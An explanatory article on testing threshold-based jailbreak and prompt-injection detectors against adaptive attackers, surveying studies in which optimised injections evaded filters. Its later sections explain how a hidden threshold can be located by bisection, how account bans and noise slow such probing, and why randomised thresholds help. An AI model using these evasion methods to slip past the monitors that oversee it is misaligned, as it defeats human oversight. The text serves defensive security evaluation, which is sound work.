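# Evaluating threshold-based defences against attackers who adapt to them

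## What is a threshold-based defence, and when is an attacker adaptive?

A threshold-based defence gives each item it examines a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Spam filters, card-fraud monitors and network intrusion detectors have long worked this way. Companies that run large language models now use similar detectors to protect their chatbots and software agents, mainly against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that a model reading it will follow them.

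People who want to get past a threshold-based defence can adjust what they send until its score falls below the threshold. How often a detector catches a standard collection of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how often it will catch someone trying to avoid it. Researchers have broken many published defences by exploiting this difference.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector is a function s that gives an input x a score s(x), where a higher score means more suspicious. The input may be one prompt, one turn of a conversation or a whole session. The defender picks a threshold t, and the defence flags x whenever s(x) ≥ t. The score can be almost anything, such as a classifier's estimated probability of attack, how improbable the wording is, or how closely a model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a refusal.

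Defenders usually set the threshold t on harmless data, by choosing the false-alarm rate they will tolerate and finding the score that produces it. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a tolerance of 1 per cent, they sort the scores and put t at the tenth highest, roughly the 99th percentile. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, did this for three publicly released prompt-injection detectors whose scores run from 0 to 1. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, far below the 0.5 that a newcomer might guess. The calibration set had 399 harmless prompts, so only about four of them determined each threshold.

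Two rates describe what a given t does. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the defence flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags. A threshold together with the two rates it produces is an operating point. Take an invented detector, which its owner tries on 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks:

| Threshold t | Harmless prompts flagged | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Detection rate |
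|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1% | 20 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5% | 88 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 20% | 97 | 97% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible t gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Joining the four points above with straight lines, and extending the ends to the corners of the plot, gives an area of about 0.96. Even with an AUROC this high, a service with 100,000 harmless messages a day would raise 5,000 false alarms a day at t = 0.5 and 1,000 at t = 0.7. If it can handle only 1,000, it misses 40 in every 100 attacks.

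Real detectors show the same problem in a worse form. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, none of the four caught more than 41.6 per cent of attacks, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak, although average AUROC went as high as 0.962. One of the four was MTK, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. MTK is designed to follow how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer inside the model. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4 per cent of one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4 per cent. At 7.6 per cent it caught all of them, so the attacks it had missed were just under the first threshold, though nobody had designed them to be.

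The false-positive rate also changes with the traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give 5 per cent false positives on a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to prompts that real users had typed. The false-positive rate on those prompts was between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent, depending on the model. A detection rate therefore means little without a false-positive rate measured on traffic similar to what the defence will face.

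### Static and adaptive detection

Everything so far treats the attacks as given. A static evaluation draws them from a set A that somebody fixed without regard to the defence under test, and it estimates

Static(t) = Pr[ s(x) ≥ t ], for x drawn from A.

An adaptive evaluation asks about the worst case. Let π be an attack policy, meaning any rule for choosing what to send, including rules that react to earlier responses. Let Π be the set of policies that the evaluation allows. Then

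Adaptive(t) = the minimum, over all π in Π, of Pr[ s(x) ≥ t ] for x produced by π.

The invented detector's detection rate can be much lower against an adaptive attacker than its static rate. At t = 0.7, the static rate is 60 per cent. If one of the 40 attacks the detector missed really works and can be sent again, an attacker who finds this out can send only that attack, and detection falls to zero. The attacker needs no new technique and only has to stop sampling from A. An average over A is therefore the wrong summary of the detector's performance when the attacker chooses the input.

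Two conditions determine which policies belong in Π. One is the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that cryptographers likewise define security against all attackers who meet a stated assumption, such as being limited to polynomial-time computation.

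The other is the harm condition, which counts an input that scores below the threshold only if it still achieves the harmful goal. Without this condition the minimum would be useless, because an attacker could "evade" any detector with a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe.

Biswas argues that "evasion alone is not an attack". An automatic rewriter took 91 real injections, proposed four innocuous-sounding paraphrases of each and kept whichever scored lowest. This raised the share that the detector Prompt-Guard-2 missed from 59.3 to 98.9 per cent. But when Biswas ran the injections against a live model, the originals worked 38.5 per cent of the time and the rewrites only 15.4 per cent, because softening the text for the detector also softened the instruction to the model. In the larger test set, about 23 per cent of the unmodified injections both escaped the detector and worked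 against the same model. If anything, then, the rewriter made the attack less harmful, though the two sets differ somewhat and their error margins overlap. A better attacker would rewrite only where rewriting helps, and Biswas regards the figure for working evasions as a lower bound, since the test used a single rewriter and four tries.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two requirements into one number, the evasion attack success rate, which is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of attacks that go undetected. Their adaptive attack on HiddenDetect, an earlier detector, succeeded against Llama-2 81 per cent of the time. HiddenDetect detected 4 per cent of these attacks, compared with 83 per cent of unadapted attacks of the same general type, so the evasion attack success rate was 78 per cent. This calculation is convenient, but it gives the true share of attacks that both succeed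 and go undetected only if the two outcomes are independent. Biswas's result is a reason to doubt that they are, so it is safer to count the attacks that did both.

No experiment can compute the minimum exactly. Carlini and colleagues note that one can estimate an average by sampling a few hundred cases and taking the mean, but that nothing comparable exists for a worst case. Testing can only give an upper bound. If the detector flags an attack 30 per cent of the time, adaptive detection is at most 30 per cent, but a cleverer attack might bring it down to 3 per cent.

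### What the attacker knows

Much of the threat model concerns what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) call an attacker who is unaware of the defence a zero-knowledge attacker. Such an attacker prepares attacks on the unprotected model and sends them to the defended one. Carlini and Wagner used this case as a minimum test that any detector should pass. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for studying it at all.

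An attacker may instead know the type of defence but not have a copy of it. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector, trains a substitute on similar data, and develops attacks against the substitute. Attacks that succeed there often work on the original detector too.

Some attackers learn only whether each query was blocked. One such answer gives them little information, but many together give them more. Carlini and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers that need only the classifier's final decision. These attacks are slow and take many more queries than attacks with access to scores.

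Knowing the threshold helps an attacker little unless they can also tell what score an input will get. If they know that t is 0.7 and can get the scores, they can keep revising an input until its score drops below 0.7. Some systems freely return scores. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, noted attacks that relied only on the labels or confidence scores a system returned to queries.

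An attacker with a complete copy of the detector can do all of this offline, without alerting anyone, and can also calculate which changes to an input lower the input's score fastest. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker this access. Their attack minimised a weighted sum of two terms, one for failing to get the harmful answer and one for looking suspicious to the detector being attacked, and they tuned the weight separately for each defence.

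How much an attacker knows about a defence is separate from how many times they can query it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude against machine-learning systems, groups attackers by whether they have no access, one query, a fixed number of queries, or unlimited queries. An attacker who knows everything about a malware scanner but gets only one try on the victim's machine is in a very different position from one who can test attacks at home first.

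The same survey criticises machine-learning papers for calling any attacker who is aware of the defence "adaptive", when security researchers take that awareness for granted and would call an attacker without it naïve. The criticism is fair. Awareness is also too weak a test, because someone who knows all about a detector and still runs an off-the-shelf attack has not adapted to it. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular defence.

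### Kerckhoffs's principle

A tester has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows about the defence. Security engineers have a standard answer from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole apparatus, so only the key may be secret. The same reasoning applies to detectors, since designs leak, staff change jobs, and many defences are public.

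A threshold does poorly as a secret key. Carlini and colleagues say that a defender must be able to replace a legitimate secret easily, and that an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A defender can change a threshold in seconds, but only within the narrow range set by the tolerable false-positive rate, and an attacker with a copy of the detector and some ordinary prompts can estimate that range without a single query. An attacker who does query the system learns from each blocked or accepted message whether its score was above or below the threshold. An encryption key has neither weakness, because one random key is as good as another and a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one.

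Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to a threshold means assuming that the attacker knows t and asking whether the defence still works. If it works only while t stays hidden, the secrecy of t is a separate mechanism that must also be defended.

### Two ways to run an unfair test

A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe the standard tests as surrogates for the true worst case, and warn that a model may do well only on the surrogate. When they built attacks that did not depend on the usual calculations, the accuracy of several recently proposed defences fell to nearly zero.

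Developers who test their own detector in good faith can still attack it too weakly. Zhang and colleagues attacked their detector, MTK, with full access to it, and it caught 76 per cent of the attacks on Llama-2. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK caught 11.4 per cent of the attacks from one family, which came from published material that nobody had tuned against MTK. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two teams set their thresholds on different harmless prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts without establishing that each one did harm. Even so, when a stock attack gets past a detector far more often than a tailored one, the most likely explanation is that the tailored attack was weak.

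Testing against an impossible attacker leads to the opposite error, where a defence is faulted for failing at something its designers never claimed it could do. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack stay within the defender's stated threat model. They say an attack outside it can be useful research but does not break the defence. The threat model must also be realistic. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask anyone who studies a set of attacker rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic situation in which those rules would apply.

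This is harder to enforce for language models. Researchers working on image classifiers could limit how much each pixel changed, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that researchers almost always let an attacker on a language model type anything. Some attacks then count as successes without achieving anything, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplied. Lenient scoring adds more of these empty successes. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 answers that a widely used automatic judge had marked as harmful, and found that 3 contained harmful information that someone could act on.

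The two errors are hardest to tell apart when deciding how much computing power to give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers a great deal, and argue that a defence is not secure in any strong sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. They are right if the defence is claimed to be robust. But if a defender claims only to increase the computing power an attack needs, the fair test is to measure how much it needs.

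## Why do defences that pass fixed attack sets fail against adaptive attackers?

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly taken defences that did well on fixed sets of attacks and built new attacks aimed at each one, and nearly all of the defences failed. The early cases concern image classifiers and the later ones concern language models. The usual threat to an image classifier is an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it.

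### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner tested the ten methods described in the first seven papers to propose detectors. They began with an attack that ignored the detectors but was stronger than those several of the designers had used. Six of the ten methods did much worse against it than their designers had believed. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of simple attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 per cent of the stronger ones and also flagged 28 per cent of ordinary images.

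Carlini and Wagner then built an attack against each of the ten detectors and evaded them all. They considered only one "not completely broken". This detector, the hardest to evade, added randomness to the classifier and flagged images on which the classifier's predictions varied. It caught 60 per cent of the examples from their first tailored attack, but a redesigned attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On small colour photographs, the attacker had to alter the image about five times as much as before, though the change was still invisible.

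In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, all of which were claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the model. The only defences they left out were two with mathematical proofs and one claimed to be secure only against attackers without that access.

Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following gradients, which show how each small change to the image affects the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences made these gradients useless, some by accident. This stopped the standard attack, but the adversarial examples still existed and could be found in other ways. Athalye and his co-authors worked out substitutes for the missing gradients and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy on attacked images fell from a reported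 46 per cent to 9 per cent for one defence, and from 32.8 per cent to zero for another, whose designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible.

The two defences whose claims held up both involved training the classifier on adversarial examples. The classifiers were only 47 and 15 per cent accurate under attack.

Designers responded to the criticism by running adaptive tests. Hardly any did so in 2017 and about a third did in 2018, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the new defences they picked from three leading conferences, in most cases leaving the defended classifier no more accurate than an undefended one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an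 earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Passing an adaptive test is therefore little assurance that a defence works unless someone also checks that the attack was strong.

### Language models, 2025 and 2026

Researchers who moved on to language models mostly went back to testing defences against fixed collections of known attacks. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) re-tested eight defences against prompt injection, using 100 test cases and two small open models. On one of the models, Vicuna-7B, the original attacks worked 56 per cent of the time without a defence and 12 per cent of the time with the best one. Zhan and colleagues then optimised attacks against each defence, with full access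 to it, and more than half of these attacks succeeded against every defence they tested on either model.

Three of the eight were detectors. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 flagged 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1 per cent of the adapted attacks on Vicuna-7B and 10 per cent of those on Llama3-8B. A language model that judged the same text caught 34 per cent of the original attacks on Vicuna-7B and none of the adapted ones. In these tests, a fully informed attacker faced one defence at a time on a small model. An outsider facing several defences at once would have a harder job, but Zhan and colleagues did not measure how much harder. They also did not measure how often the detectors flagged harmless content.

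Nasr and colleagues went further, attacking twelve defences of four kinds. Only the four filters are threshold-based. The test used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while reading content that may contain injections. An automated search proposed variants of an injection, saw how the agent and the filter responded, including the filter's confidence score, and tried again, up to 800 times per scenario. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were:

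| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so they don't count as having passed a static test here. PIGuard did pass one, and then failed against the adaptive attack in 71 per cent of scenarios. It was the most robust of the four filters, but an agent protected by it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' small gains would remain if the threshold were set to keep false positives at a practical level.

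A company could make the search harder by withholding confidence scores, but that would not have stopped the people who entered a prize competition that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside the automated tests. More than 500 people with limited information about the systems they were attacking produced hundreds of successful injections against the filters. On 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence attempted by both the entrants and the automated search, the search succeeded on 69 per cent, while at least one entrant succeeded on each.

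The other eight defences do not score inputs against a threshold, but they failed in much the same way. Three add instructions or markers to the prompt. Two of these let through as little as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. Another three train the model to resist attacks. One, MetaSecAlign, let through a reported 2 per cent of fixed attacks but 96 per cent of adaptive ones. The last two rely on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One of these, MELON, let through 76 per cent of attacks from a search that had no information about it, and 95 per cent when the attacker had its full description.

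These high rates depended partly on the underlying model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of scenarios, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that monitors which judge groups of similar queries cut one unmodified attack's success rate from 77 per cent to 0. Attacks adapted to the monitors, however, succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time.

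### Tuning on the test attacks

Most designers build a detector by collecting known attacks and harmless inputs, then adjusting it until it separates the two. If they test it on the same collection, or on another from the same sources, a good result shows that it recognises attacks of that sort. The detector may be relying on any feature that happens to distinguish the two groups, even one unrelated to the harm.

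Carlini and Wagner found that one detector distinguished adversarial images of handwritten digits from ordinary ones by a statistical difference at the edges of the pictures. In that data set, the edge pixels of ordinary images are almost always completely black, and the attacks had left faint marks there. The difference had looked like a basic property of adversarial examples, but an attacker could avoid it by leaving the edges alone, and on colour photographs it disappeared without anyone trying to hide it.

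Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. The public collections of attacks are small, so a filter can easily overfit to them. Overfitting is a more serious fault here than in most machine learning. A model that has partly memorised its examples may still do fairly well on new ones that resemble them, but an attacker has every reason to send something that doesn't. Nasr and colleagues add that defences reporting near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

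A designer can tune a defence to an attack even without a fixed list. One of the nine defences from 2018 changed how the classifier received its pixels, and its designers also trained the classifier on adversarial examples generated during training. They reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30 per cent, well below the roughly 50 per cent that the same kind of training achieved without the pixel change. The pixel change had weakened the attack used in training, so the classifier learned from adversarial examples that were too easy.

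*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates injections against whatever defence it is testing, supports adding the new attacks to the training set because the detector then recognises more kinds of attack. But the benchmark can then run the same search against the retrained detector, and so can an attacker, who can always act after the defender.

Retraining would stop adaptive attackers only if the detector learned to rely on a feature the attack needs in order to work. Biswas's rewritten injections came close to this case, because the wording that made them look harmless also stopped many of them from working. Many other attacks can look harmless and still work. Nasr and colleagues report that the injections that got past the filters often read like routine workplace notes. A filter strict enough to block them would also block real notes, so the defender cannot fix the problem by lowering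 the threshold.

### A sample of past attackers

Even if nobody had tuned a detector on the fixed attack set, testing on that set would make it look more robust than it is, because the attacks come from people who were trying to beat other systems, usually older ones.

A fixed attack set can become so outdated that it no longer measures the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place. Any filter added to that model, even one that did nothing, would therefore have recorded an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75 per cent of scenarios.

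An automated attack can use a lot of computing power and still miss most of a defence's weakness if it is not optimised against that defence. Zhan and colleagues tested defended agents with two sets of attacks, one optimised against an undefended agent and the other against an agent with the defence in place. Against a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, the first set succeeded 24 per cent of the time on Vicuna-7B and the second 76 per cent. Against a defence that paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it, the rates on Llama3-8B were 8 and 54 per cent.

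Part of the gap between static and adaptive results can also come from which cases are tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two for several defences and warns against choosing a defence on static results. But its static rates come from 420 cases, and its adaptive rates come from a subset of 40 described as vulnerable. Some of the gap would probably appear even if the adaptive attack were no better than the static one.

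### Retrying

A static test usually gives each attack one chance. An attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. If each variant has a probability p of getting past the detector and doing its harm, and the variants succeed or fail independently, then the chance that at least one of n variants succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a detector stops 95 per cent of variants, so the probability p that a variant gets through is 0.05. After 14 variants, the attacker has a slightly better than even chance of having succeeded. After 50, the chance is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. To keep the overall chance of success over 50 tries to 5 per cent, the detector would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of variants. An attacker with 1,000 tries would still have a 63 per cent chance of getting past that detector.

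The formula assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. A service that suspends accounts after a few blocked messages reduces n, but by less if the attacker has many accounts or a private copy of the detector.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and the attacker's real chance of success may be higher or lower than it implies. Variants of one idea tend to resemble each other, so a detector that catches one may catch them all. In an extreme case, the detector misses every variant for 5 per cent of attack goals and catches every variant for the rest. An attacker with a randomly chosen goal then has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the detector, whether they try one variant or fifty.

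Now suppose the detector has exactly one of twenty possible weaknesses, the attacker doesn't know which, and each variant exploits a different one. Each variant again has a 5 per cent chance, but one of the twenty is certain to succeed. Real attackers can also learn from their failures, which raises p as they go. When Nasr and colleagues trained an automated attacker against Data Sentinel, the other defence with a hidden test, it did badly at first. After a few rounds it found some examples that partly worked and quickly improved on them.

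Nasr and colleagues' results for PIGuard show the effect of resemblance among attempts. Their search succeeded in 71 per cent of scenarios, and half of those successes, or about 35 per cent of all scenarios, came within 46 queries. If every query in every scenario had had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have been a little under 1 per cent, and 800 queries would have been enough in more than 99.9 per cent of scenarios, but the search failed in 29 per cent. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and repeating the same kind of search in those did little for the attacker. The researchers saw progress level off after 100 to 200 queries and suspected that searching in parallel would help more than running longer.

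*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, notes that repeatedly revising the latest attempt can produce many similar attacks. Its adaptive test therefore gives extra weight to kinds of attack it has tried less often.

Attackers still succeed more often against current systems when they have more tries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 per cent when the attacker had the full budget. A test that counts only first attempts can report almost no successes. When Jain, Hartmann and Li scored only the attacker's opening turn in *Adaptive Adversaries*, they measured a success rate of 0 to 1 per cent.

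### Does it follow that the next defence will fail?

The three studies of image classifiers and the two larger ones on language models covered 52 defences, and 50 of them failed at least in part. That 96 per cent failure rate is less reliable than it looks as an estimate of the next defence's chance of failing. The two language-model studies overlap, since both include Protect AI's detector and the trick of repeating the user's request after the outside text. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote four of the five papers, so the record partly reflects what one very capable attacker and his collaborators can do. "Failed" also covers everything from total collapse to a partial loss of accuracy.

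Even if every defence in a sample fails, others may withstand adaptive attack. If one defence in five could, thirteen picked at random would still all fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.8^13).

A more serious worry is that researchers may choose to attack the defences they expect to break. There is little sign of this in the work on image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took almost every relevant paper from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues were more selective, but they looked for papers accepted at leading conferences, with one defence for each distinct idea, and reported on every defence they had initially selected. If anything, these criteria favoured defences that looked strong.

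The evidence on language models has a more important gap. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside content, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They argue that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. That is a fair criticism of the defences' value, but the failure of all twelve defences they tested is not evidence about defences of this kind, just as the 2018 results are not evidence about the two defences with proofs.

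*AutoDojo* included CaMeL, which held up best along with another defence, ROPE. Both restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, such as the address for an email, without trying to recognise malicious text. It was still an open question in June 2026 whether defences that control actions can survive a really strong adaptive attack, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

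Publication also introduces bias, because a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injections, describes an attempted adaptive attack that made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. The paper leaves these runs out of its robustness results, because an attack that makes no progress is not evidence that the defence is strong. That was the right decision, but if everyone follows the same rule, readers will see the attacks that worked and rarely learn how many failed.

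Selective publication can also bias the evidence in favour of defences, because designers whose defence fails their own adaptive test may never publish it. One recent defence that held up in such a test is *MINE* (2026), a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents. An attack written with full knowledge of the filter succeeded only 4.76 per cent of the time on one data set and 23.20 per cent on another. This is better evidence than any result from a fixed attack set, but it comes from one attack design by the people who built the filter. Almost all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed a test by their own designers.

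The past record best predicts what will happen to defences that share the causes of earlier failures. If a detector scores the content of a message, learned from known attacks and has been tested only on a fixed set, a determined attacker who can retry will very probably get past it. The record is weaker evidence against a defence that works differently, or whose designers attacked it hard before making any claims. The two defences from 2018 that survived fit this pattern, since their designers had used strong attacks and reported accuracies that looked unimpressive for the time.

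A detector that is expected to fail against adaptive attackers can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer of protection because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. Successful attacks also took a median of 46 queries against the agent protected by PIGuard, compared with 13 against the undefended agent, which gives a defender watching for repeated attempts more time to notice them.

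## Does it help to hide, randomise or move the threshold?

Most of the attacks described so far were against a fixed threshold. A defender can try to make the threshold harder to exploit by keeping it secret, drawing it at random, or adjusting it to recent traffic.

### Keeping the threshold secret

An attacker who can see whether a service blocks each message can learn a little about its threshold, t, every time they send one. Suppose the attacker knows only that t lies between 0 and 1, and can write a message with any score they like. They first send one that scores 0.5. If the service blocks it, t is at most 0.5, and they next try 0.25. If not, t is higher, and they try 0.75. Each message halves the remaining range, so k messages leave a range of width 1/2^k, and ten locate t to within about a thousandth.

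Attackers can rarely control a score this finely, because changing one word of a prompt may make the score jump. An attacker with a copy of the detector can still measure t by scoring a few hundred messages offline, sorting them by score and bisecting the list. Without a copy, an attacker cannot measure t this way but may not need to, since getting one harmful message through is enough.

Bisection also gets many of the attacker's messages blocked, so account bans make it harder. If the threshold is one of 1,000 equally spaced values, an attacker who can have only one message blocked has to start at the bottom and go up one value at a time, which may take 999 queries. An attacker who can have two blocked can take large steps until the first block and then search the last gap one value at a time, which takes at most 45 queries. The maximum falls to 19 with three blocked messages and 10 with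 no limit. Bans therefore protect the threshold only if attackers find it hard to get even a second or third account.

A defender can also delay or withhold the answer. For example, a bank can accept a suspicious payment order but hold the money while it investigates, so the sender doesn't learn at first that the payment was flagged. This works where the defender can still prevent or reverse the harm. It works less well for a chatbot, because the operator cannot take back dangerous instructions the user has already read.

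Adding random noise to the score makes each answer less reliable. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated a defender who gave partly random answers. These answers misled an attacker who took each one at face value, but a more careful attacker sent each probe several times and discarded those that got inconsistent answers. Repetition reduces the attacker's error only with the square root of the number of queries, so locating t to within a tenth of the noise's standard deviation takes more than a hundred queries. The noise also makes answers less reliable for harmless messages that score close to the threshold.

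An attacker can use a detector's answers to learn more than its threshold. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a detection rule from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn the same rule from the detector's answers. The attacker's task is easier than the defender's, because some rule of the right type is certain to fit those answers perfectly. "Efficiently" means that the number of examples needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the accuracy wanted, which may still be more than an attacker with a few accounts can collect. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments with spam filters, the better of two learning algorithms also gave the attacker the better copy.

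A tester can measure what secrecy contributes by running the same attack with t known and with t unknown. Suppose the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the attacker knows t, but 30 per cent of the time when they don't know it and are limited to 100 queries. Publishing only the 30 per cent figure would conceal that the defence depends on keeping t hidden and holding attackers to about 100 queries. The defender has to show that both are realistic.

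### The argument over obscurity

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the result with t known is the one that counts. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, objected that the principle overrates attackers. He argued that cryptographers no longer assume attackers have unlimited computing power, but still treat the attacker as an "omnipotent programmer" who will find any practical attack that exists. Real attackers have to invent their attacks, which can be hard even when they have the system's complete code. Pavlovic imagined a cipher that nobody could break without proving that P ≠ NP, an open problem with a $1 million prize. The cipher could safely protect a $1 million bank account, because breaking it would require a proof worth more than the money.

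Pavlovic also complained that standard definitions of security let the attacker probe the system but don't let the system probe the attacker. He sketched a game in which two sides push against each other's borders. A defender who only pushes back eventually loses. One who gives up a little ground to draw the attacker in, and learns from the attacker's moves, wins in the long run, though Pavlovic acknowledged that this defender must start with enough territory and face an attacker who takes every bait. Security teams do something similar with honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract attacks.

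Neither argument gives much reason to keep a threshold secret. Pavlovic conceded that reverse engineering is too easy to be a reliable obstacle, and in his first argument the attacker can see the code. The protection has to come from the difficulty of inventing an attack, which was slight for the language-model filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. The second argument is a good reason to use silent alarms, which let a defender study an attacker's probes, but it applies equally well when everyone knows t.

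The usual case for Kerckhoffs's principle rests on experience. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) modelled it mathematically, as a game in which well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Examining a closed system takes more effort than examining an open one. Malicious hackers usually have more to gain from a flaw, so more of them are willing to make the extra effort, while well-meaning hackers tend to prefer open systems. Park and Park proved that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof also requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without effort.

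This is a strong argument against hiding how a detector works, but it applies to whole systems rather than single settings. A company can publish its detector and invite researchers to attack it while keeping t private. Another limitation is that flaws in the model become harmless once a well-meaning hacker reports them, whereas a detector's owner may have no good fix for a reported evasion. The sensible policy is to publish the design and keep the threshold private where doing so has no downside, without claiming that this secrecy adds security.

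### Choosing the threshold at random

A defender who draws a new threshold for each message has no fixed value to leak. The attacker may find out how often each threshold is used, but not which one will apply to the next message.

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) analyses randomised thresholds as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. In the paper's running example, an attacker trying to guess a server's password chooses how many guesses to make per second, and the defender chooses how many login attempts per second should trigger an investigation. The defender commits to a probability for each threshold. The attacker sees these probabilities, but not which threshold was drawn, and picks the attack that gains the most on average.

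An invented example with two thresholds shows how it works. An attack weak enough to stay under the strict threshold always gets through and is worth 2 to the attacker. A strong attack stays under only the lax threshold. It is worth 10 if it gets through and costs the attacker 10 if the defender catches it. If the defender uses the strict threshold with probability p, the strong attack is worth on average

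10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p.

The attacker is indifferent when 10 − 20p = 2, which gives p = 0.4. If the strict threshold applies more than 40 per cent of the time, the weak attack pays better. Suppose also that the strict threshold flags 5 per cent of harmless messages and the lax one 1 per cent, as two of the thresholds in the first section's invented detector did:

| Strict threshold used | Average value of strong attack | Value of weak attack | False-positive rate |
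|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 6 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 60% | −2 | 2 | 3.4% |
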